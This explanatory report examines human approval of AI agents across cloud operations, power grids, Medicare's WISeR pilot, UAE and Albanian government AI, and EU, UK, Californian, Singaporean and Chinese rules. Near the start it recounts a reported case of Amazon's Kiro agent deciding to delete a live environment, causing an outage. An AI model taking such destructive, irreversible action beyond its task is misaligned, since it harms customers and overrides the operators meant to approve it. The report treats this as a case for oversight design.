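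The two accounts agree on more than Amazon's denial suggests. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. If the Financial Times is right that Kiro decided to delete the environment, both those permissions and the agent's judgement contributed. The permissions made the deletion possible. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but might well have realised that customers were using it. A fixed script would have deleted it only if a programmer had written that step.

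Amazon says it has since added "numerous safeguards", which reportedly include mandatory peer review and staff training. Peer review restores the approval by a second person that was missing in December. It will help most if the reviewer sees the planned deletion itself. A reviewer who sees only the engineer's request for access may have good reason to approve it, and the agent could still delete the wrong system later.

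The incident was small compared with the AWS outage of October 2025, which took many companies' websites and apps, including ChatGPT, offline for 15 hours. But if the same role had covered a storage service that thousands of companies depend on, the same decision could have done much more harm.

### What governments advise

Cybersecurity agencies treat systems that control physical equipment, which they call operational technology (OT), as a separate problem. Examples include the controllers that open a dam's gates or dose chemicals in a water plant. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

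The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", by which they mean preventing physical harm to people and property. They also say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because it may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false data. At a water plant, an agent could therefore summarise pump records but shouldn't decide whether the chlorine level is safe.

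The agencies distinguish between passive systems, which make recommendations that staff can put through their existing procedure for plant changes, and active systems, which change the controls themselves. With an active system, a problem may grow before operators notice it. For these systems, the agencies recommend requiring a person to step in under certain conditions, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees with the first.

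CISA and its partners also give technical advice that would limit an agent's mistakes even if the reviewer missed them:

- **One-way data.** The plant sends data out to the AI system, which has no permanent connection back into the controls.
- **A fallback.** If the AI fails, the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation.
- **Separate records.** The AI has its own identity in the logs, much as each of BNY's agents has its own login.

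A fallback to manual operation only works if staff still know how to run the plant. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose those skills, and suggest training them to check its output against other sensors and their own senses. False alarms are also a danger because they distract operators. In the agencies' fictional example, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and one requirement is that false alarms are rare. The main risk they name is that staff replace a part too early, which costs money, but there is plenty of time for a person to check the prediction first.

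The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law. CAISO's arrangement fits the guidance well because Genie only advises. Genie also runs in OATI's own data centres, which already held CAISO's data.

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced a second document, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically on agents. The guidance covers agents in general, not only those near physical equipment.

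PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the main advice, which is never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A passage quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

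By that standard, the permissions behind the AWS interruption were too broad whether or not the agent made a poor decision. A level 4 telecom network is harder to judge, because adjusting one mast's signal may be low-risk but the network as a whole carries emergency calls. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands to grow and advises companies to keep records of how they reduce the risks (*American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, 2026).

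### Faults that leave no time to ask

When a tree falls on a high-voltage line, current can surge through the line and damage equipment. The grid usually has to disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second. An operator can't read an alarm in that time, let alone approve a response. A language model would typically be too slow as well.

Power grids had automatic protection long before AI agents existed. A device called a protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and, if either crosses a set limit, signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. Nobody approves each disconnection, but engineers set the limits and tested the relay beforehand. The operator then has minutes, rather than milliseconds, to decide how to reroute power and when to reconnect the line.

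This is also advance authorisation, but it gives the relay much less freedom than the office manager gave her purchasing agent. A relay can do very few things, and engineers can test how it responds to almost any current it might receive, whereas an agent can take different steps from one run to the next.

How long a decision can wait therefore affects which checkpoint makes sense:

| Event | Time to act | What acts | When a person decides |
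|---|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a power line | A fraction of a second | Relay and circuit breaker | Beforehand, by setting the limits |
| Failed mobile mast | Seconds to minutes | Compensation software, perhaps started by an agent | Beforehand, by setting goals and limits |
| Planned maintenance on the grid | Hours to months | Staff, with an agent's report | At each request |
| Deleting a cloud system to repair it | Usually minutes or more | Engineer or agent | Before the deletion |

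Speed is a poor reason to skip approval in the last two rows. Questioning the deletion would have taken a few minutes, whereas Cost Explorer was down for about 13 hours. Speed is a stronger reason in the case of the mobile mast, because callers have no signal while they wait for an engineer. There, the company can let the agent start a tested process and block it from making any other change.

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because AI may be too slow for the controls. Human approval adds more delay, so the advice works if conventional automation still makes the fastest decisions and AI handles those that can wait for a person. It would work badly if a company replaced a relay with an AI agent and required an operator to approve each disconnection.

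Automatic protection can also cause trouble when many devices react at once. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* describes an event on 10 July 2024, when a fault on a transmission line in the eastern United States led to six faults in succession. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts dropped off the grid almost together. Each may have had good reason to protect its equipment, but together they suddenly left the grid with more power than it needed, and its frequency rose briefly to 60.047 hertz, slightly above the normal 60.

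AI could create similar problems on a slower timescale. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which researchers gave AI to a growing number of grid operators. Beyond a certain point, the grid's overall performance fell because operators without AI struggled to respond to the unexpected actions of those who had it. Although this result comes from simulations rather than a real grid, it suggests that approving each operator's actions separately may not be enough, since every action can look sensible to the person who approves it.

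Some AI already adjusts electricity use without human approval, but in small steps. In a RAND simulation of a very cold week in Europe, software that automatically controls heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. If the software makes one office two degrees too cold, somebody can turn the heating up, but the same mistake in thousands of buildings at once could strain the grid. The operator therefore also needs to limit how much demand the software can change at one time.

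## Government services and decisions

People who are badly served by a government's AI can't switch to another government, as shoppers can switch shops. In the US, Medicare provides public health insurance to people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Since January 2026, the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), has had private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. A clinician must review every refusal. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI agents much more broadly but has said little about who will check them. Albania's prime minister has given a piece of software the title of minister.

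### WISeR: the path of one request

The Medicare pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company reviewing requests in each state. CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that traditional Medicare has always reviewed claims but rarely made doctors ask permission in advance. WISeR added 13 services to the short list that need advance permission, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS chose services with a history of fraud or overuse and left out emergencies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group suing CMS for records, cites an estimate that the pilot could affect up to 6.4 million people.

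Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a steroid injection. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out what happens:

1. The doctor sends a request and the patient's records to the contractor, either directly or through the regional company that processes Medicare claims.
2. The contractor checks that the patient and the treatment fall within the pilot, then uses software and clinicians to compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules.
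3. If the request meets the rules, the contractor approves it for 120 days.
4. If it doesn't seem to, a clinician has to review it and confirm this before the contractor can refuse.
5. The doctor should have an answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.

In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS says that it wants approvals to be automatic wherever possible and that technology alone can never issue a refusal. This is a form of exception review that depends more on whether the decision is an approval or a refusal than on the amount of money involved.

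| Outcome | Who has to look at the request | Does the contractor earn money? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Software may be enough | No |
| Refusal | A clinician | Yes, if the refusal stands |
| Dismissal because details are missing or the request is outside the pilot | Nobody has to review the medical need | No |
| No answer | Nobody | No |

The last row turned out to be important because a patient who waits two months for an answer goes without the injection, just as she would after a refusal. But the rule about clinicians doesn't protect her while she waits.

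After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty. She can't file a formal appeal until she has given the injection, billed Medicare and had the claim denied. She also has to warn the patient before the injection that Medicare may not pay, so one of them has to risk the cost before anybody can appeal.

Doctors may also skip the request and treat the patient at once. Medicare then holds the claim while the contractor asks for the records, and a clinician reviews every such claim, whether it is approved or denied. Treating first avoids the wait for approval but leaves the doctor unsure whether she will be paid.

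It isn't clear how many of the contractors' systems are agents in the sense used here. EFF says the public knows little about them. Some may plan their own steps when reviewing a patient's records, while others may be fixed workflows that check for a few required documents.

### How the contractors earn their money

The contractors earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request, and nothing when they approve one. For each refusal that stands, the payment is

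b × (1 − w) × 25% × q

where b is what Medicare typically spends on that treatment in the area, w the share of such claims that Medicare already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, and q a multiplier for quality. The multiplier is 100% for a contractor that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for one that earns 60% to 84%, and 90% for any lower score.

If a treatment costs Medicare $2,000 and Medicare already refused 10% of claims for it, a contractor earns $450 per refusal with a good score and $405 with the worst possible score. The $45 difference gives contractors little reason to be accurate, a criticism EFF also makes of the multiplier.

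CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists stronger deterrents. The contractor loses the whole payment if the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal. It also pays to review every resubmission, and it can earn only one payment per patient for the same service. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment from contractors that perform badly or remove them from the pilot.

Most of these deterrents work only if somebody contests the refusal. If a contractor wrongly refuses 100 of the $2,000 treatments and doctors overturn 60, it still earns $18,000 from the other 40. An audit could find those 40 errors only if CMS examines enough uncontested refusals. According to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the pilot, CMS's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

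Starting in July 2026, CMS will also exempt doctors with a good record. A doctor who submits at least ten requests in an assessment period and has at least 90% of them approved can skip the process for a year or more. The contractor may then ask for records on no more than ten of her claims a year, so in effect it monitors her instead of reviewing each case. Contractors may set the bar below 90% but not above it. This limit is sensible because contractors can't earn anything from an exempt doctor's requests, which gives them a reason to exempt as few doctors as possible.

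### What the first months produced

About a month before launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Innovaccer missed the 5 January deadline for its online portal. CMS extended the deadline to 5 February, and Innovaccer missed that too. CMS then demanded a plan to fix this and threatened to withhold payment.

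Hanson reports that CMS sent letters to four of the six contractors between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, hadn't sent any decision letters. Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of refusals. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and said the faults had not affected its clinical reviews.

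The records that EFF obtained mention one request that waited 83 days and show that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix refused more than it approved, according to the same records. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, citing The Washington Post, reports that in Texas, officials estimated that 62% of requests succeeded on the first try. A high refusal rate could mean that many requests were unjustified, that doctors hadn't learned what documents to send, or that the reviews were poor. The share of refusals that doctors later overturned would help distinguish these explanations.

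The best evidence on the pilot's effect comes from health researchers Neprash and Barnett, who published their findings in the medical journal JAMA in October. They compared the change in service use in the six states during the first half of 2026 with the change in the rest of the country. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that services outside the pilot didn't change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

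The study can't show whether patients missed treatment they needed, which Neprash calls the key question. Some injections and implants that Medicare pays for do patients no good, and patients are better off without them. But the fall also includes people who were still waiting for an answer, and perhaps people whose doctors gave up on asking. Ohio might help separate these causes, because if Innovaccer did approve everything at first, any fall there in those weeks came from delay or discouragement, not refusals.

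Doctors and hospitals report harm from the delays. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. These doctors and hospitals dislike the pilot and earn money from the treatments, but CMS confirmed the backlogs in its own letters.

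Congress hasn't decided whether to end the pilot. In June 2026 a House committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to end the pilot. The vote followed party lines, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot going expires on 11 December. Democrats, who proposed the resolution, take control of both chambers on 3 January. CMS still plans to add services. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possibilities, and a three-day wait would matter far more for those than for most of the services the pilot now covers.

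### Whether the clinician's review is a formality

Critics of WISeR doubt that a clinician's signature protects patients. According to TechTarget, they argue that busy clinicians often defer to the software, the automation bias described at the start. EFF says the safeguard depends on whether reviewers have enough time and the authority to overrule the AI.

CMS responds that a licensed clinician, not a machine, makes any recommendation to refuse a request, and that audits, lost payments and appeals discourage bad recommendations. Cohere Health, the contractor for Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and is "never used to deny care".

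Even if Cohere's statement is true, the software may still influence the clinician's decisions. If it approves the easy cases, she sees only requests that it did not approve, and knowing this may make her look for a reason to refuse. The software can also influence her through the information it extracts from the file. If it misses a page showing that the patient has already tried physiotherapy, she may refuse a request that meets every rule after what looks like a genuine review.

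The two contractors with 20,000 refusals can probably afford to review each one properly. They averaged at least 160 refusals each per working day. If a careful review takes ten minutes, that is about 27 hours of work a day, or three to four full-time clinicians at each company. Even at $300 an hour, each review would cost $50, while the company could earn $450 from refusing a $2,000 treatment. The problem is that a reviewer who overrules the software costs her employer that $450, whereas a BNY employee who corrects a payment saves the bank from a loss.

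CMS could answer much of the criticism by publishing how long clinicians spend on each request and how often they approve requests that the software flagged. If they almost never approve flagged requests, either the software is very accurate or the review is close to a formality. A second review of a random sample by clinicians with no stake in the result would show which explanation is right.

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. It found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before it took effect. CMS maintains that the pilot does not change what Medicare covers or anyone's right to appeal.

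### The rules for US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets general rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This includes effects on access to insurance and government services. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

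The memorandum gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for such systems. Agencies must test a system before use, assess its likely impact, monitor it afterwards and train the people who operate it. They must also provide human oversight suited to the use and, where feasible, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. People affected by a decision should have a way to seek human review or appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a written waiver. Limited pilots can also qualify for an exemption.

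The memorandum does not require a person to approve each decision. An agency could let software grant routine benefits and have staff handle appeals, if it judged that oversight suitable. WISeR is therefore stricter about refusals than the memorandum. The memorandum is also an instruction to agencies, unlike European data protection law, which gives individuals rights against some automated decisions.

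### The UAE's plan for half of government

On 23 April 2026, the UAE's cabinet announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) reports that Vice-President Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed oversees the plan, and that ministries will introduce agents in phases after assessing their performance.

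Most of what has happened since then is preparation:

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| April | Announced the target | A promise |
| After the announcement | Showed early agents for public services to more than 400 officials at a retreat | Some agents exist |
| August | Held a workshop on strategy for more than 100 federal officials | Planning |
| November | Approved a strategy and FedAI, a shared platform for building and running agents | A base for future agents |
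| November | Named 17 partners for the platform | Suppliers |

The second row, from The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*, is the best sign that any of the agents work. However, it reports a demonstration to officials, which doesn't show how many residents have used the agents or what the agents may decide. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) describes FedAI as a way for ministries to develop agents without each having to build its own system. The partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud. FedAI could make later launches much faster, but so far it is a platform with a list of suppliers rather than a service.

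The deadline has become vague. Two years from the announcement would be April 2028, but reports in August and November still described the target as "within two years".

The UAE's 50% target is even vaguer, because it covers "sectors, services and operations", which are hard to add up. A ministry with ten services could say it has met the target if agents check the documents for five of them, even if staff make every decision. If it counts services, it could also fall short after automating one very common permit, even if agents then decide nine-tenths of its cases. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, an executive at the UAE lender Reem Finance, calls 50% achievable if it means services that AI assists, particularly simple ones with many cases. He thinks trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex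 areas. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC says the country has the computing power, but redesigning procedures will be the hardest part and take several years.

UAE officials have described human supervision of AI agents in different ways. Mondal quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, as saying that AI can carry out a series of actions "without human intervention" (*UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government sectors*). In August, Huda Al Hashimi, a senior official, summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

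Her phrase would fit almost any arrangement, from a minister who sets a policy and lets agents decide every case to a clerk who approves each permit. A resident's protection depends on whether an agent can refuse an application alone, whether a person reads the file if the applicant objects, and which official answers for a mistake. WISeR's rules specify the first two.

The government also says it will measure performance by speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI. A department under pressure to adopt agents quickly has a reason to choose light supervision, because every approval slows the process. It therefore matters a good deal whether "quality" includes the share of wrong decisions.

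### Diella, a minister in name

Albania's government launched Diella in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where citizens request official documents. The state IT agency developed the assistant with Microsoft. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister for public procurement and said it would make public tenders free of corruption. An animated woman in traditional dress then gave a speech in parliament on the software's behalf, and the opposition protested that the appointment was unconstitutional.

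Albania's constitution reserves ministerial posts for people who could sit in parliament, so software can't hold one. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister. He is politically answerable for it, much as he would be for any other government computer system.

Diella's title also didn't give it the power to award contracts. Rama described a gradual transfer of tender decisions from ministries to the software. But under Albania's 2020 procurement law, the public body buying the goods or works runs the tender, and its officials evaluate the bids and approve the result. A losing bidder can complain to the Public Procurement Commission. Unless parliament changes that law, officials have to make the award, though the software can advise them.

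| Question | Diella as Rama presented it | The legal position |
|---|---|---|
| What does it decide? | Eventually, who wins public tenders | Nothing binding by itself |
| Who signs? | Not explained | Officials of the public body that is buying |
| Who is answerable? | The "minister" | Rama for the system, the public body for the award |

The software can still do harm. Suppose a town wants to repair a road and Diella ranks eight bids. The officials who sign may not have time to read all eight, so the ranking could effectively decide the contract. If Diella misread the best bidder's experience, that company would have to complain about the town's decision, and could do so effectively only if it learned how the software had ranked the bids. Reuters reported at the launch that the government gave no details of human oversight and didn't address the risk of somebody manipulating the system.

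Software could make some forms of corruption harder because it can't be bribed, and it can apply the same test to every bid and record the result. But corruption often enters a tender earlier, when somebody writes requirements that only a favoured company can meet. If a road contract requires a machine that only one local firm owns, that firm will win even an impartial evaluation. To prevent this, Diella would have to check the requirements too, and somebody independent of the buyer would have to act on what it found.

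## What general laws and official guidance require

Medicare requires a clinician to review every refusal, but few rules that apply across sectors go that far. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to overrule certain systems, and EU data protection law restricts some decisions that software makes alone. Guidance from Singapore and China leaves companies to decide exactly where a person must give approval.

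These rules treat the office manager's agent, which buys paper and toner, very differently from an agent that screens applicants for a warehouse manager's job. The screening agent reads 400 applications, sends the best 20 to a recruiter and rejects the other 380 by email.

### The AI Act: a person who can overrule the system

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only "high-risk" systems. It requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

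The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things the system must enable these people to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The second column applies them to the recruiter.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | She knows that it handles career breaks badly, and notices a shortlist with nobody over 40 |
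| Stay aware of automation bias | The screen reminds her that a score is an estimate |
| Interpret the output correctly | She can see why an applicant scored 35 out of 100 |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can move a rejected applicant to the interview list |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | She can halt it before it sends the rejections |

Article 14 requires that the recruiter be able to do these things, but it doesn't require her to do them for each applicant. A provider could therefore build in an approval screen, or let the agent work and provide a dashboard with a stop button. The oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

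The article requires approval beforehand in one case. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers who consider two checks disproportionate can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

The Act's main list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes recruitment but not buying office supplies. Article 14 therefore doesn't apply to the purchasing agent, whether its order is worth €400 or €400,000. It normally wouldn't apply to agents that shop for consumers, quote for freight or repair payment instructions either. An EU counterpart to Medicare's WISeR pilot would probably be high-risk, because the list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential services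 such as healthcare.

Annex III classifies a system by its intended purpose, which is hard to apply to agents that can do many jobs. If the office manager also asks her purchasing agent to rank job applicants, she may turn it into a high-risk system. Under Article 25, her company could take on the provider's duties even though it didn't build the agent.

The Act exempts certain systems that perform a narrow procedural task, such as a hiring tool that checks whether every applicant attached a driving licence, but it never exempts a listed system that profiles people. An agent that scores applicants on their experience and likely performance almost certainly profiles them. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

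Companies were originally due to meet the high-risk duties for hiring from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect, according to the law firm Cooley. National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for Annex III uses, including employment, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

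Some screening agents may be exempt from the duties for longer. The Act generally covers a system already on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether replacing the language model inside an agent, which a supplier may do several times a year, counts as such a change.

### GDPR: decisions that software makes alone

Job applicants in the EU already have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. European regulators treat Article 22 as a ban, so an applicant doesn't have to object first.

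The rule again mostly doesn't cover the purchasing agent, because ordering toner from a company isn't a decision about a person. But if the agent stopped hiring a self-employed cleaner who depends on the contract, the cleaner might be able to rely on Article 22.

The recruiter takes part only in the decisions about the 20 applicants on the screening agent's shortlist. Because nobody takes part in the decisions about the other 380, the employer would need one of three exceptions: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can still give her side, contest the decision and have a person step in.

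Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities suggest that the contract exception could apply, for example, to a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically find suitable candidates without automated sifting. That argument is weak for 380 rejected applications, because the recruiter could read them all in under 13 hours at two minutes each.

The employer can avoid the ban by involving a person in each decision. According to the guidelines, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who opens a list of 380 names and clicks "reject all" does not meet this standard, even though the records would show that a human made the final click.

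Courts have examined whether human review is more than a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case involving drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the drivers' cases, but the court found that the company hadn't shown the employees' role was much more than symbolic.

In December of that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA. The company argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that ranks job applicants for employers, if their recruiters almost always follow the ranking.

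Article 22 is therefore stricter than Article 14 for this agent. A recruiter who could overrule the ranking but never looked at the 380 might satisfy Article 14, provided the system gave her the necessary information and controls. But she would have taken no part in those decisions, so the employer would still need an exception under Article 22.

### The UK: decide first, review on request

The UK kept the GDPR's rule when it left the EU, then loosened it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations with an ordinary legal basis for using the data have been able to make most significant decisions about people by software alone, without having to meet one of the three exceptions.

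In return, the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention if they ask for it and let them contest the outcome. Most applicants therefore get human review only if they request it after being rejected.

The old approach still applies, in a narrower form, to sensitive data such as health, religion or trade union membership. An employer generally can't use such data in a fully automated decision without explicit consent or a legal basis that meets a substantial public interest test. A CV that mentions a long illness could trigger the stricter rule, so a British employer has a reason to keep that information from the agent.

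The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. It also lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a later minister could tighten or loosen the standard without a new Act.

The change makes the result depend much more on whether applicants ask for a review. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects 20 of the 380, and two of those 20 ask for a person to look again. Even if the reviewer corrects both mistakes, 18 suitable applicants have lost their chance. The same problem arises when nobody contests a Medicare contractor's refusal, but an applicant may have even less reason to suspect an error because she rarely knows who else applied.

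### California: no dismissal by AI alone

In September 2026 California adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work in October 2025 because he considered it too broad.

Suppose a warehouse's software flags 40 workers for missing their targets. The employer can't let the software dismiss them without a person taking part. If a manager spends 15 seconds confirming each dismissal, he may not learn that one worker was slow because of an injury. Her protection depends heavily on whether his confirmation is enough to make the dismissal a human decision, which is the question the Amsterdam court faced in the Uber case.

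A ban on firing by AI doesn't help the 380 applicants, but separate rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency cover hiring. From January 2027, the larger businesses subject to the state's privacy law must warn applicants before software replaces human judgement in a hiring decision and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

The agency's definition of human involvement is similar to the one in the European guidelines. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. An employer whose recruiter meets these conditions for each applicant doesn't have to offer the opt-out, so companies have a practical reason to make the review genuine.

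### Singapore: limit the agent's powers first

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's IMDA published in January 2026, is voluntary but gives much more detailed advice on agents than these laws do. Singapore's data protection law has no general counterpart to Article 22, so an applicant there who is rejected by software has less legal protection.

Under the framework, a company first limits what the agent could do if it went wrong by choosing which tools and data it can reach. The company then decides where a person should approve. The purchasing agent might read the stock list and order from two suppliers, but have no access to payroll or the company's main bank account. Mondaq's Chinese-language guide to approval points summarises the framework's methods as access controls, guardrails, human approval, logs and monitoring.

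IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints. Its examples include changes to sensitive data, final decisions in high-risk fields, and actions people can't easily undo, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. It also suggests a check when an agent behaves unusually, for instance by opening a database it doesn't need for its task.

A strict reading of this would require the purchasing agent to ask before every payment. But the framework also suggests letting users set their own thresholds, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount, which implies that smaller ones can go through without it. A company could sensibly follow this advice by letting the agent spend $400 on returnable paper but requiring it to ask before buying a non-refundable printer.

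The screening agent clearly should stop for the recruiter's approval before it sends the 380 rejections, because they can't be unsent and each one decides something important for an applicant. The recruiter could still approve the whole batch without reading it, so IMDA also advises companies to train overseers and check over time that their oversight works.

### China: three kinds of decision

China's national policy framework sorts an agent's decisions by who should make them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued it on 8 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Its title translates roughly as "Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents".

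A Chinese-language legal commentary on Mondaq describes the framework as a policy document, but one that shows where regulators are heading. The framework's opening principles, which the newsletter Sinocism prints in Chinese with an English translation, call for a system that fits existing rules, relies on industry self-discipline and has clear "red lines".

Clause 6, according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, asks for clear boundaries between:

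- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that need the user's authorisation
- decisions that the agent may make by itself.

The clause gives no examples. For the purchasing agent, a company might reserve the choice of a new supplier for the office manager, let the agent place orders within a budget she has authorised, and let it compare prices on its own. Another company could reserve every order for the office manager and still follow the framework.

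Users must also keep "the ultimate decision-making authority over autonomous agent actions" and know what the agent is doing. This probably means that they can see what the agent has done, stop it and reverse it where possible, since actions that needed approval beforehand would not be autonomous. If the agent orders returnable toner, the manager can still decide to send it back. But if it has emailed a supplier to accept a three-year contract, it is too late for her to decide, so a company that takes the clause seriously would have to put such emails in one of the first two groups.

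Clause 6 is broader than the industry's 4 November pledge, which, according to Lianhe Zaobao, promises users final control only over important matters.

How strictly authorities supervise an agent depends on where a company uses it. Under clause 11, regulators decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors and key industries, and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and everyday entertainment, supervision relies mainly on companies' own assessments, reports, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The purchasing agent would probably get this lighter supervision. The screening agent is harder to classify because a company could describe it as office software even though it affects people's livelihoods.

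China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives rejected applicants a firmer basis for challenging a decision. Article 24 lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their rights and interests, and refuse a decision made only by automated means. As in the UK, how much this helps depends largely on whether the applicant knows that software made the decision.

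The framework is meant to promote companies' use of agents as well as control it. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official cites the risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control, but also the government's target of more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027. Xinhua reported in November that 40.3% of Chinese companies had adopted agents in the first half of 2026, up from 17.3% at the end of 2024. Requiring approval for every action would make the target harder to reach. Geopolitechs describes the Chinese approach as deploying first and governing along the way.

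On 6 November the industry ministry issued a notice with more specific rules for phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed, Xinhua reports. Manufacturers must test how the agent works with the device as part of the existing approval process for telecom equipment. The technology news site ITHome reports that when a manufacturer updates an agent on devices already in use, the ministry organises an expert review before the company can formally offer the new service.

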